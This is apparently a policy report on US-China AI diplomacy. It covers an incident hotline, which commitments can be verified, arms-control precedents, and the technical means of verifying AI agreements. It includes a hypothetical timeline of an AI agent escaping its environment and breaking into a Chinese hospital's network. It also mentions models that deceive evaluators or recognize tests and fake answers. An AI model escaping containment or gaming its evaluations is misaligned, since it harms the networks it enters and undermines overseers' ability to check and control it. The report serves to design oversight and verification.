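- **Hour 2.** Investigators trace the traffic to a data centre in the United States. They cannot tell whether a company, a criminal or an American agency is behind it. The Chinese duty officer sends the times and network addresses through the channel and asks whether Washington knows anything.
- **Hour 2, 10 minutes.** The American desk confirms that it has the message, says that it does not know yet and promises another by hour 4. It starts calling the data centre's owner and the laboratories.
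- **Hour 3.** The company checks its systems, finds the agent and stops it.
- **Hour 4.** Washington sends the exact time of the shutdown. It says that a private company was running the agent, that it has found no sign of government direction and that it does not yet know why the agent left its environment.
- **Hour 6.** The company discovers that the agent also entered the network of a pharmacy chain in Wuhan. Chinese officials had not noticed. Washington tells them.
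- **Hour 9.** The hospital restores its records. Both desks have informed ministers, but they do not wake the presidents, because the agent has stopped and the damage is limited.
- **Day 2.** Washington sends a written summary. Engineers from both sides agree to review the case the following month.

The message at hour 4 does not prove that the disruption was an accident, because a government that had ordered an attack could write the same words. But Chinese investigators can check their own records to see whether the traffic stopped at the shutdown time. The message at hour 6 is better evidence, because a government attacking China would be reluctant to reveal a second break-in that nobody had found.

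Beijing noticed the problem first. If the channel had carried only warnings from the responsible side, no message would have gone out until hour 4, and probably later, because the company started looking only after Washington called. The channel therefore has to carry questions as well as warnings.

Without the channel, a Chinese diplomat might have reached the right American office that afternoon, Washington time, or it might have taken days. Meanwhile, China's security ministry would have had evidence of an intrusion from the United States and no American explanation. If a patient had died, the pressure to respond would have been much greater. Even a prompt and honest message would not have removed the anger, but it might have directed it at a company instead of the American military.

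### What the governments have not settled

EconoTimes published the latest detailed account of the real channel on 17 November 2026. At that point, no one had yet announced who would staff it, the threshold for notification, or the duties that would follow an alert.

The channel and the planned memorandum on military crisis communication could both fail to cover an AI agent that escaped from a defence contractor. It is also unclear whether a government could use the channel to ask questions or only to send warnings.

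The two governments may have made progress in private, and the unconfirmed talks of 27 November would have been the natural occasion. Defining an incident could easily take them several more rounds of talks, but they could name the two duty desks and exchange a test message much sooner, since neither step requires an agreed definition.

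## Choosing commitments that need little verification

Governments use the incident channel only to pass on information. Promises to act or refrain from acting are harder to agree on, because a side that keeps its word may suffer if the other secretly does not. During the Cold War, governments kept some agreements with almost no inspection and broke others on a huge scale. Whether an agreement held usually depended more on what each side stood to gain by cheating than on how far it trusted the other.

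### Four questions about any promise

An official can judge a proposed commitment by asking four questions:

- What would a violator gain?
- How likely is the other side to find out?
- How much harm would the violation do before it came to light?
- Would each side keep the rule for its own reasons, even without an agreement?

How much verification a commitment needs depends on what a government would gain by breaking it and what it would lose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government gains g points a year by breaking a rule but loses k points a year in benefits it had from following it. Each year the other side has a chance d of discovering the violation, and the violator loses 12 points if that happens. The violation lasts 1/d years on average, so the violator comes out ahead on average if (g - k)/d is more than 12.

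| Invented rule | g | k | d | Average years before discovery | Net gain before discovery | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 3 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 6 | No |
| Hard to check | 3 | 0 | 10% | 10 | 30 | Yes |
| Hard to check, but useful to both sides | 3 | 4 | 10% | 10 | -10 | No |

The hard-to-check rule would become workable only if the yearly chance of discovering a violation rose from 10% to at least 25%. The rule that is useful to both sides needs no detection. If a violation harms the victim by 5 points a year, the victim loses an average of 10 points under the easy-to-check rule and 50 under the hard one. This is a reason to avoid the hard one even if cheating seems unlikely. The formula is a poor guide when all the harm comes at once, as it would with an unintended nuclear launch.

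### Four commitments on AI

These ratings are rough judgements about conditions in late 2026.

| Commitment | Violator's gain | Chance of detection | Harm before detection | Own reasons to keep the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Small | Very low | Possibly catastrophic | Very strong |
| Human involvement in major military action | Speed in battle | Low | Heavy in wartime | Strong for starting an operation, weak for single strikes |
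| Testing before release | A few weeks' head start | Moderate for public models | Moderate, but permanent if anyone can download the model | Fairly strong |
| A limit on large training runs | Possibly the lead in AI | Low | Large | Weak |

**Nuclear use.** The Lima pledge to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons can hold without checks because both governments would want the rule anyway, though neither could tell from outside whether the other had broken it. Leaders who let a machine decide on nuclear war would give up their greatest power. The Chinese Communist Party is especially unlikely to do this, because it regards command of the armed forces as a foundation of its rule. But a government that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders may want a system that retaliates without them. The Soviet Union built one in the 1980s, called Perimeter, but by most accounts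 it left the final decision to officers in a bunker. The Pentagon believes China is working towards launching its missiles on warning of an attack, which would leave a human only minutes to decide.

**Major military action.** Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in several ways, and the answers to the four questions differ greatly depending on which description is used. No president is likely to let software start a major operation, so a rule that a human must launch one would need almost no enforcement. A rule that a human must approve every strike would be much harder to keep, because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. A drone that chooses its own target can keep operating without that link, so a side that obeyed the rule could lose battles to one that did not.

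Neither version is easy to check. If an officer approves 120 targets an hour on a computer's recommendation, he has 30 seconds for each, but the record would still show a human decision every time. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. Armed forces do not want a rival examining their weapons, and the software in a mobile device is hard to inspect even with access.

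The two militaries could at least make a broken promise easier to prove afterwards. Each could keep a log of who approved each operation and when, and give the other a digital fingerprint of the log every day. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the log but does not reveal its contents. After a disputed strike, the accused side could disclose the relevant entry, and the other could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had rewritten it. Nobody could tell from the log whether the officer had thought about the decision. Neither military is likely to accept this soon, so for now Washington can realistically ask for no more than a published text.

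Both governments have their own reasons to test powerful models before release, because a dangerous one would harm their own citizens first. American laboratories already have voluntary testing agreements with CAISI. China has required security assessments of many public generative AI services since 2023, although these deal largely with political content. A joint commitment would therefore have to list the risks each side tests for, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Otherwise a developer could comply by checking that its chatbot avoids forbidden topics.

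Outsiders can check some of this by testing a model once it is public. This would be easier for Washington than for Beijing, because Americans can download many Chinese models, whereas the leading American companies keep their models on their own servers and restrict access from China. A good result would not prove that the developer had tested the model before release. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that public checks miss models that a government or company uses only internally, and that a dishonest developer might recognize a test and fake the answers.

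More seriously, the commitment to test models before release would not have prevented the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian health portal, because both happened while the systems were still being tested. The two governments should add a promise that developers will securely contain models during training and testing. This would also serve each country's own interests, because the first networks an escaped agent reaches may well be domestic.

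**Large training runs.** A limit on training does badly on all four questions. A secret violator might take the lead in AI, and the side that complied might learn of the violation only when the new model appeared. Critics in both countries already fear that a limit would make their country fall behind, so neither government is likely to keep one for its own sake. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the United States might not need an agreement if export controls and very strong security around its models preserved its lead.

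Testing and containment are therefore the most promising new commitments for the AI dialogue. A training limit would have to wait for much better means of verification, which governments have developed before, but only over years.

### How Europe moved from notices to inspections

The *Final Act* of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, signed in Helsinki in 1975, required very little. States were to announce large exercises, but only on "a voluntary basis". The Soviet Union was to give notice only of exercises within 250 kilometres of its European borders. States chose whether to invite observers, and none had a right to carry out inspections.

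The weakness of these rules became clear in September 1981, during the crisis over the Polish trade union Solidarity. The Soviet Union held a very large exercise near Poland and announced it without giving the number of troops. The United States called this a violation but had no procedure for finding out more.

In September 1986, the same 35 states adopted the Stockholm Document, which was far stricter. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* gives the full text.

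| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises to announce | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | 250 km from its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| Observers | By voluntary invitation | Compulsory invitation from 17,000 troops |
| Long-range notice | None | One year above 40,000 troops, two years above 75,000 |
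| Inspection | None | On demand, with no right of refusal |

A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection by land, air or both. The other state had to answer within 24 hours and, within 36 hours of the request, admit up to four inspectors, who then had 48 hours to inspect. A dispute over whether the suspicion was reasonable could not delay them. To prevent harassment, no country had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state. A host could also keep inspectors out of sensitive sites. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported at the time that negotiators had spent many hours on the exact procedures, so that a host could not steer inspectors away from what they had come to see.

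The change was mainly political. At a follow-up meeting in Madrid that ended in 1983, the states agreed that any new measures must be verifiable and cover the whole of Europe. The Stockholm conference opened in January 1984, and for the first 18 months Moscow argued for general declarations while NATO argued for concrete rules. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and met Reagan in Geneva that November. In late summer 1986 the Soviet Union agreed to inspections on its own soil, and the conference finished within weeks. American officers carried out the first inspection, of a Soviet exercise near Minsk, in August 1987.

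The Helsinki notices gave diplomats a working system to improve, and the Soviet notice of 1981 showed them what was missing. There is little evidence that the notices persuaded Moscow to accept inspectors. It accepted them only under a leader who wanted better relations with the West and a smaller military burden. Early AI commitments may likewise stay modest for a decade, so they should be worth having even if nothing stricter follows.

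### Leaving out what neither side could check

Negotiators on nuclear testing spent years arguing over inspections. Explosions in the atmosphere spread radioactive dust across borders, which is how American aircraft detected the first Soviet test in 1949. Small underground explosions were harder to identify because they could look like earthquakes on a seismometer. Washington wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union, while Moscow suspected the inspectors would be spies. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviets were offering no more than three.

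The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests. It required no inspections because each side could detect tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space by its own means. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground. Both sometimes let radioactive gas escape across their borders, which the treaty prohibited, but neither went back to testing in the open air.

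A similar compromise on AI would cover the models that companies release but not those they use internally. It would be easier to negotiate, but it might leave out the models that most need covering. Moving nuclear tests underground protected the public from most of the fallout, but the best-known AI incidents of 2026 involved systems still under test. If the governments leave internal models out of a testing commitment, the incident channel should at least cover them.

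### Measuring explosions together

The two countries eventually settled part of the underground dispute by taking measurements together. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, and the treaty went unratified for 16 years. Much of the argument was about geology. The hard rock beneath the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves well, so an explosion there looks larger from a distance than an equal one in Nevada.

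Private scientists went first. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near Soviet and American test sites. By July an American team was recording in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from Semipalatinsk. There were no Soviet tests to measure because Gorbachev's moratorium was in force. When testing resumed in 1987, the Soviet authorities made the Americans switch off their instruments during the explosions. The team still collected useful data on how the local rock carried seismic waves. The team's presence also showed that Moscow would accept American equipment in a long-closed area.

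The governments then ran the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet specialists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American specialists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans preferred to bury a cable near the bomb and calculate the size of the blast from how fast the shock wave crushed it. The Soviet experts preferred seismic readings. The two sides tried both methods on the same explosions, so they could compare their accuracy and see how much each method intruded on the host's secrets. They signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

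The experiment helped because the two governments had already agreed on a limit and were arguing about how to measure it. AI has no agreed limit, so joint measurements could not settle such a dispute, but they could still show both governments which rules each would be able to check.

### The ban that the Soviet Union secretly broke

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

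The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then expanded its own weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat hid much of the work. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

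The Soviet Union was tempted to cheat because the United States had given up its own biological weapons, so cheating offered a capability its rival lacked. The chance of discovery was low because the same equipment can produce vaccines and weapons. Nixon's advisers had concluded that the United States did not need biological weapons because it had nuclear ones, but Soviet military leaders still wanted biological weapons. The United States kept the ban without inspections, so the lack of inspections does not by itself explain the Soviet violation, though it does explain why the violation could last so long.

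A limit on training is the proposed AI commitment that would most closely resemble this case. Data centres, like fermenters, have many legitimate uses, and a violator could gain a great deal. A government that signed such a limit without good verification would rely on its rival's restraint where the rival had the most reason to cheat.

### What outsiders can see of AI

Large AI projects need chips, buildings and electricity, all of which leave evidence. Factory output, export licences and customs records help analysts estimate how many advanced chips a country has, although smuggling and China's own chip production make the estimates less reliable. Satellites can photograph data centres, their cooling equipment and their power lines. If 100,000 advanced chips each draw 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, they need about 140 megawatts, which a government would find hard to hide at a single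 site.

Large models might not have to be trained at a single site. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to spread training across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors would have to check small facilities too.

Outside observers cannot see the software, the model's weights or the purpose of a computation. Intelligence agencies may steal some of this information, but Harack and colleagues doubt that spying could give a state reliable, continuous knowledge of what runs in all of a rival's data centres. Spying can help catch a false declaration, for example by finding a site the rival left off its list.

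The size of a computation is also an imperfect guide to danger. Baker and colleagues study only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and they note that much smaller systems may be enough for some military tasks. Algorithms also improve, so developers can do more with the same number of chips each year. The researchers therefore think a limit on computing power could only delay a given capability, giving governments time to prepare defences.

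### What a full verification system would have to do

Baker and colleagues divide verifying a rule on large AI projects into four tasks. The verifier must confirm that a developer ran the computations it declared, that those computations followed the rule, that known data centres ran no large computations the developer left out, and that there are no secret data centres. A cheater will exploit whichever task the verifier does worst. As a hypothetical example, if inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a violation through each of the first three tasks but only a 20% chance of finding a secret data centre, their chance of catching a careful cheater would be about 20%.

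Some of the methods for these tasks already exist.

| Method | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and intelligence | In use | Reveal little about what a computation is for |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Could start soon | Depend on staff who are willing to talk |
| Confidential computing on existing chips | On sale and tried in AI tests | Might not withstand an attack by a major power |
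| Devices that record traffic between chips | To be designed and tested | Need installation in the rival's data centres |
| Power meters and similar sensors that estimate computing work | To be designed and tested | Small violations may fall within the margin of error |
| New security features in AI chips | Years away from wide use | Each side must trust the chip's maker |
| A neutral data centre for sensitive checks | To be built | Must keep secrets from both governments |

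Whistleblowing would probably work better in the United States than in China. An American employee who reported a violation to an international body might lose their job, while a Chinese employee could face espionage charges. Baker and colleagues think staff interviews and whistleblower programmes could each verify an agreement if they worked well, but concede that their effectiveness is unclear. Harack and colleagues would not make an agreement depend on either method, but value both as an independent check that governments could set up quickly.

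Confidential computing is the most useful technical method available now. A chip runs an agreed program on encrypted data and signs the result, so each side receives the answer without seeing the other's data. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration of such an exchange by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants could inspect the code before it ran on private data from more than one organization. Nvidia's recent chips support the technique, and Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have introduced or announced versions of it.

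Harack thinks it is good enough for ordinary commercial models but would not rely on it for state secrets, because it was not designed to resist a determined attack by the United States or China. Suspicion of foreign chips is another obstacle. In July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including a possible backdoor. Nvidia denied there was one.

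For more sensitive work, Harack and colleagues propose a system that starts during training, when equipment in the developer's data centre makes digital fingerprints of the data and code. The developer later brings the same data and code to a neutral data centre that both governments have helped to build and guard. The fingerprints show whether the material is genuine. The other government then runs its tests there, and only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", leaves the building. The tests can also stay secret, which matters because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them, and because a test on biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge.

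Harack and colleagues think governments could design and install the recording equipment perhaps within months if they made a concentrated effort. They judge that rules on data centre computations can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious work. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful but warn that a cheater could probably get around the new hardware until researchers make substantial progress. The two groups share an author, Miles Brundage, so their optimism is not entirely independent. No state has yet made a real attempt to defeat either system. A government should therefore treat five years as a research target, not as a date when it can safely accept a training limit.

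### Joint technical work that could begin now

American and Chinese engineers could work on verification before their governments agree on any limit. Bucknall and colleagues considered this one of the safer areas for rivals to cooperate in, and several projects would reveal very little.

- **A common test record.** Engineers could agree on a one-page form that states which version of a model a developer tested, for which risks, when and by whom. They could start from a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarizes. The brief covers how to confirm independently that a developer conducted its safety tests properly. A UN text would suit Beijing, and Washington could use it without accepting any UN authority.
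- **A confidential test of a public model.** The two sides could repeat the OpenMined demonstration with a model that anyone can download. If the security failed, neither would lose a secret. They should try the method on both American and Chinese chips, since each side will want to see it work on hardware it trusts.
- **A measured training run.** This would be the nearest equivalent to the Joint Verification Experiment. A host would train a small, harmless model and record exactly how much computing it used. Visiting engineers would estimate the amount from power meters and network equipment, and the two sides would compare the figures. They would then repeat the exercise with the host trying to hide part of the work.
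- **A contest to defeat the equipment.** *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends exercises in which experts look for ways around a verification system. Each country could give the other's engineers a prototype and invite them to break it. A device that survived would earn more confidence than one that only its makers had tested.

Each government could also act separately by following the advice of Harack and colleagues to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that a future inspector could visit the data centres without seeing the equipment. A country that ignores this advice now may later have a good reason to refuse inspections, whether or not it is cheating.

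As with private talks, American participants should first get legal advice on export rules. The Chinese side may also need approval to share test data. Using small clusters of older chips in a third country would reduce both problems and keep visitors out of the laboratories each government most wants to protect.

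## Moving to formal negotiation

The Washington summit of September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed to exchange views, which officials can do without settling anything. Four things change when officials start to negotiate.

Each negotiator needs a mandate, usually written instructions on what he may offer, what he must obtain and what he has to refer to his capital. American law also requires the US negotiator to consult the Secretary of State before concluding an international agreement, so Bessent could not conclude one on the Treasury's authority alone. Both sides have to accept an agenda, which makes it harder to raise unrelated grievances. They then work on a shared text, with square brackets around the words they dispute. A government that walks away from a half-finished text has to explain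 which sentence it could not accept. Both governments could let the Geneva talks lapse in 2024 with little consequence because there was no draft to abandon.

### From Johnson's letter to SALT I

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) took more than five years from the American proposal to the signing, and the delegations were negotiating for less than half of that time. President Johnson proposed talks in a letter to Soviet Premier Kosygin in January 1967. Kosygin showed interest but set no date, and at Glassboro that June he rejected the American case against missile defences. On 1 July 1968 Johnson announced that the two countries would begin talks soon. The two governments planned to announce his trip to the Soviet Union on 21 August. On the evening of the 20th, Soviet Ambassador Dobrynin told him that Warsaw Pact troops were entering Czechoslovakia, and Johnson cancelled the announcement.

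Nixon took office in January 1969, reviewed his options for months and hoped to trade arms talks for Soviet help with Vietnam. The delegations first met in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, almost 15 months after the cancelled announcement.

The delay probably did lasting harm. Four days before the invasion, the United States had made its first flight tests of missiles carrying several warheads that could each hit a separate target. It began deploying them in 1970. SALT I did not limit them, and the Soviet Union deployed its own a few years later. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences earlier. The Pentagon wanted these weapons, so a ban might have failed in 1968 too, but compliance would have been easier to verify before the tests were complete.

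Gerard Smith led the American delegation and Vladimir Semenov the Soviet one. By the end of 1970 they were stuck, because Moscow wanted to limit missile defences first and Washington insisted on limiting offensive missiles as well. Kissinger and Dobrynin took up the problem in their back channel. On 20 May 1971 the two governments announced a compromise to concentrate on a treaty on defences while also agreeing on some offensive limits.

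Smith learned of this bargain only shortly before the public did. Earlier that month in Vienna, Semenov had sounded him out on ideas that Kissinger, without Smith's knowledge, was already discussing with Dobrynin. Kissinger worked without the delegation's experts and made at least one serious mistake by letting Dobrynin think that missiles on submarines might stay outside the freeze. The Americans needed most of a year to bring them back in. In May 1972 the delegations were still drafting in Helsinki while Nixon, Kissinger and the Soviet leaders settled other clauses in Moscow. Smith flew in for the signing on 26 May and later criticized the whole method in his memoir, *Doubletalk* (1980).

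The back channel broke a deadlock that the delegations had failed to break for a year. Trump and Xi may have to break a deadlock over an AI text in this way, but their chief negotiators should hear about it the same day and receive a written record in both languages.

### The missing definition of a heavy missile

SALT I produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and a five-year Interim Agreement that froze the number of offensive missile launchers. The Interim Agreement also barred both countries from converting launchers for light land-based missiles into launchers for heavy ones. The delegations could not agree on what made a missile heavy, so they left the definition out to get the agreement signed. The United States stated separately that it would count as heavy any missile significantly larger than the largest light one then in service.

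In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began putting a new missile, the SS-19, into converted silos. It was much larger than the SS-11 it replaced, and critics in the United States accused Moscow of cheating. Moscow could truthfully reply that it had never accepted the American definition of a "heavy" missile. The two governments did not agree on a definition until the SALT II treaty of 1979, which set the threshold just above the SS-19.

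Leaving out the definition made it possible to sign the agreement in 1972, but it damaged American support for arms control for years afterwards. Bessent's phrase "major military operation" could cause the same problem. If a Chinese drone swarm sank a patrol boat without a human decision, Beijing could say that the operation was not a major one.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The closest US-China precedent for a negotiated AI commitment is Barack Obama and Xi Jinping's promise on 25 September 2015 that their countries would stop stealing each other's business secrets through hacking.

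Washington had been pressing Beijing for more than a year. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that profited from their thefts. At the end of August, less than a month before Xi's state visit, the Washington Post reported that the administration was preparing such sanctions against Chinese companies. Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the party's head of domestic security, to Washington with a large delegation, and the two sides worked out most of the deal in several days of talks.

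In the text they both published, the United States and China promised that neither would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer to give its companies a competitive advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, such as the theft of millions of American government personnel files, a breach Washington had disclosed that summer. The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help in investigations, to hold ministerial meetings twice a year and to set up a hotline.

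The American security company FireEye checked the results in *Red Line Drawn* (2016). It followed 72 groups it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests, and it counted 262 network break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. The groups were active in about 60 victims' networks in February 2013 and in fewer than ten by May 2016.

The agreement cannot explain the whole fall, because the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their promise. FireEye gave weight to several other causes. Xi was centralizing control of the armed forces and punishing corruption, which left less room for officers who hacked for private clients. The indictments and the threat of sanctions had also made the consequences of getting caught more serious. The hacking may also have become harder to see as work moved from the military to the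 more careful Ministry of State Security, and FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected. The pressure and the military reforms probably caused most of the fall, and the agreement gave Xi a respectable way to present a change he wanted partly for his own reasons.

The improvement did not last. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative reported that Chinese commercial hacking had continued. That November Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the agreement, although he thought the agreement had reduced intrusions at first. In December the Justice Department charged two men with hacking technology companies for the Ministry of State Security, and American officials called this a breach of the 2015 promise. China denied it. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so Beijing had less to lose by disappointing Washington.

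A current dispute could again test the wording of the 2015 text, which bars knowing support for theft. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The agencies said the companies probably acted with "Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than knowing support. It is also unclear whether asking a public chatbot millions of questions counts as theft.

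### Statement, executive agreement or treaty

The three usual legal forms differ mainly in whose consent they need and in what happens when a later government dislikes them.

| Form | Consent needed in Washington | Strength | Weakness | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | The president's | Quick, and easy to revise | No legal duty | Cyber promise of 2015 |
| Executive agreement | The president's alone if he has the authority, otherwise a majority in each house | Binds under international law and can set out procedures | Congress may resent its exclusion | Hotline, 1963 |
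| Treaty | The president's and two-thirds of the senators voting | Puts the Senate on record | Slow, and a third of the Senate can block it | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 |

Nixon used both binding forms in 1972. The Senate approved the treaty on missile defences by 88 votes to 2, and both houses approved the Interim Agreement by resolution. Even a treaty is not permanent. President George W. Bush withdrew from the missile defence treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate.

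Kyle Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported, but the incident channel does not need a treaty. An executive agreement would suit it well. The United States and the Soviet Union used executive agreements for the hotline, the 1971 promise to report nuclear accidents, the rules on incidents at sea and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. An executive agreement would turn the two governments' press lists into one text with duties, which a new president could not simply forget.

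A joint statement suits a promise on testing or military AI, because neither side could yet say exactly what compliance means. A limit on military AI might need approval from Congress in any case. A 1961 law bars the president from committing the United States to militarily significant limits on its armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress, though lawyers could dispute whether an AI model is an armament.

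### Should AI stay in the trade channel?

Trade ministers lead the AI dialogue because they were already talking. Transport Topics (2026) reports that Bessent and He Lifeng have met regularly for a year and a half on tariffs, rare earths and TikTok. Both can reach their presidents quickly, and each knows what the other can deliver. In 2024 the foreign policy officials who handled AI had none of these advantages, and their talks ended after one round.

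The drawback is that these meetings exist to exchange concessions. China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026) reports that the Kuala Lumpur truce suspended American export controls on companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. The two men who discuss AI accidents therefore also decide whether those controls return. In a July video call with Bessent, He complained about recent American restrictions. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) cites a source familiar with the talks who described American complaints in the same channel and warned that China's escalations "will have consequences".

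Beijing could, for example, offer to name its duty desk for the incident channel in return for an extension of the truce, which runs until 10 January 2027 according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Washington would then be making a trade concession to get a warning line that protects both countries, and Beijing could close the line whenever tariffs went up. Some AI disputes are already turning into trade disputes. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, host Andrew Polk and analyst Kendra Schaefer discuss a new Chinese argument that a ban on distillation would be an unfair trade practice.

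In the 2015 agreement, Washington used the threat of sanctions over hacking to get a promise on hacking. Although economic pressure produced the agreement, it does not support trading concessions across unrelated issues. Washington did not offer to lower steel tariffs in return, so a dispute over steel gave Beijing no excuse to resume hacking.

A lack of expertise is easier to fix than difficulties in bargaining. The new US-China Board of Trade, part of the same set of arrangements, first met by video on 13 November. Its working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. If farm specialists can meet within two weeks, the same ministers could set up a group of AI model testers. China's commerce ministry announced the farm meeting the day after it ended, but no similar notice about the November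 AI round had appeared by early December.

Moving the dialogue to the foreign ministries now would take months and lose the dialogue's main advantage. A better arrangement would keep Bessent and He as chairs and give the AI group its own leaders and meeting dates, along with a written rule that it meets even when a trade round is cancelled. Bessent and He could still break that rule, but they would have to do it openly. The group should also hear from the companies, since analysts told The Straits Times that the lack of private-sector involvement was a weakness of the September arrangement.

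### Military AI and other countries

Neither chair has authority over his country's military. Bessent does not oversee the Pentagon, and He Lifeng is a vice premier in the State Council, whereas the People's Liberation Army answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi heads. Military AI therefore needs separate talks between defence officials, perhaps alongside the planned memorandum on crisis communication. Separating the two would also protect the civilian talks, because armed forces are reluctant to discuss their systems, and rules on weapons are much harder to verify.

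Separating the two groups has a drawback, because the same model may write software for a bank and plan operations for a navy. The groups could limit the problem by using the same definitions and agreeing to send any unexplained incident to the civilian duty desk first.

Beijing would like other countries to have a voice, while Trump opposes anything that looks like global regulation. Washington and Beijing can write a text faster than 190 governments can, and their countries are home to the developers of the most powerful models. But other countries suffer from the accidents too, as Australia did in June. In 1963 three governments wrote the Limited Test Ban Treaty and then opened it to all countries, and more than 100 joined. The 2015 promise on commercial hacking spread similarly when the G20 leaders adopted a version of it two months later. Washington and Beijing could publish their AI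 text and invite other countries to make the same promise, which would give Beijing wider participation without giving any international body authority over American companies.

Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that he expects federal cooperation to be slow and that California could go first and build trust. The Constitution forbids states to make treaties, but California has signed non-binding climate agreements with Chinese ministries. It could discuss incident reporting under SB 53 with Chinese officials, though it could not promise Beijing anything about what federal agencies would do.

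### Duties on developers before release

Several proposals from the autumn of 2026 would take the talks beyond warnings. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri argued that an incident notice helps only after something has gone wrong, so the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. MacCarthy and Schonander had given a reason for this in May, citing an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

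Chinese experts made related suggestions in Hong Kong, in the days after Amodei and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, published essays on 30 November calling for more caution. They opposed a general slowdown, but Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted to treat AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

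Both governments already have some control over releases. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) describes American export controls as an unofficial licensing system for powerful models and says China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. But the two systems apply at different times. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao says China's binding rules apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Regulators can then examine its training data and algorithms. China's newest safety framework also covers models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, but it is only guidance. Amodei would put independent evaluators inside the laboratories with continuous access during training, which no Chinese rule provides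 for and no American law requires.

A draft would bring out these differences at once. Take this invented sentence:

> Each government [will require] [will encourage] developers to test [frontier models] [models offered to the public] for agreed dangers before release.

Beijing could accept "will require" for public services because it already has such rules. Washington has relied mainly on voluntary testing agreements, and Trump has said he is reluctant to add new guardrails, so American negotiators would prefer "will encourage". "Models offered to the public" matches Chinese law but leaves out the internal models that caused the worst incidents of 2026. "Frontier models" would cover those, but the two sides would have to define the term, and "before release" would still be too late for a model that escapes during training. The specialists should go back to comparing test methods if they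 find that the two governments disagree widely on all of these bracketed terms.

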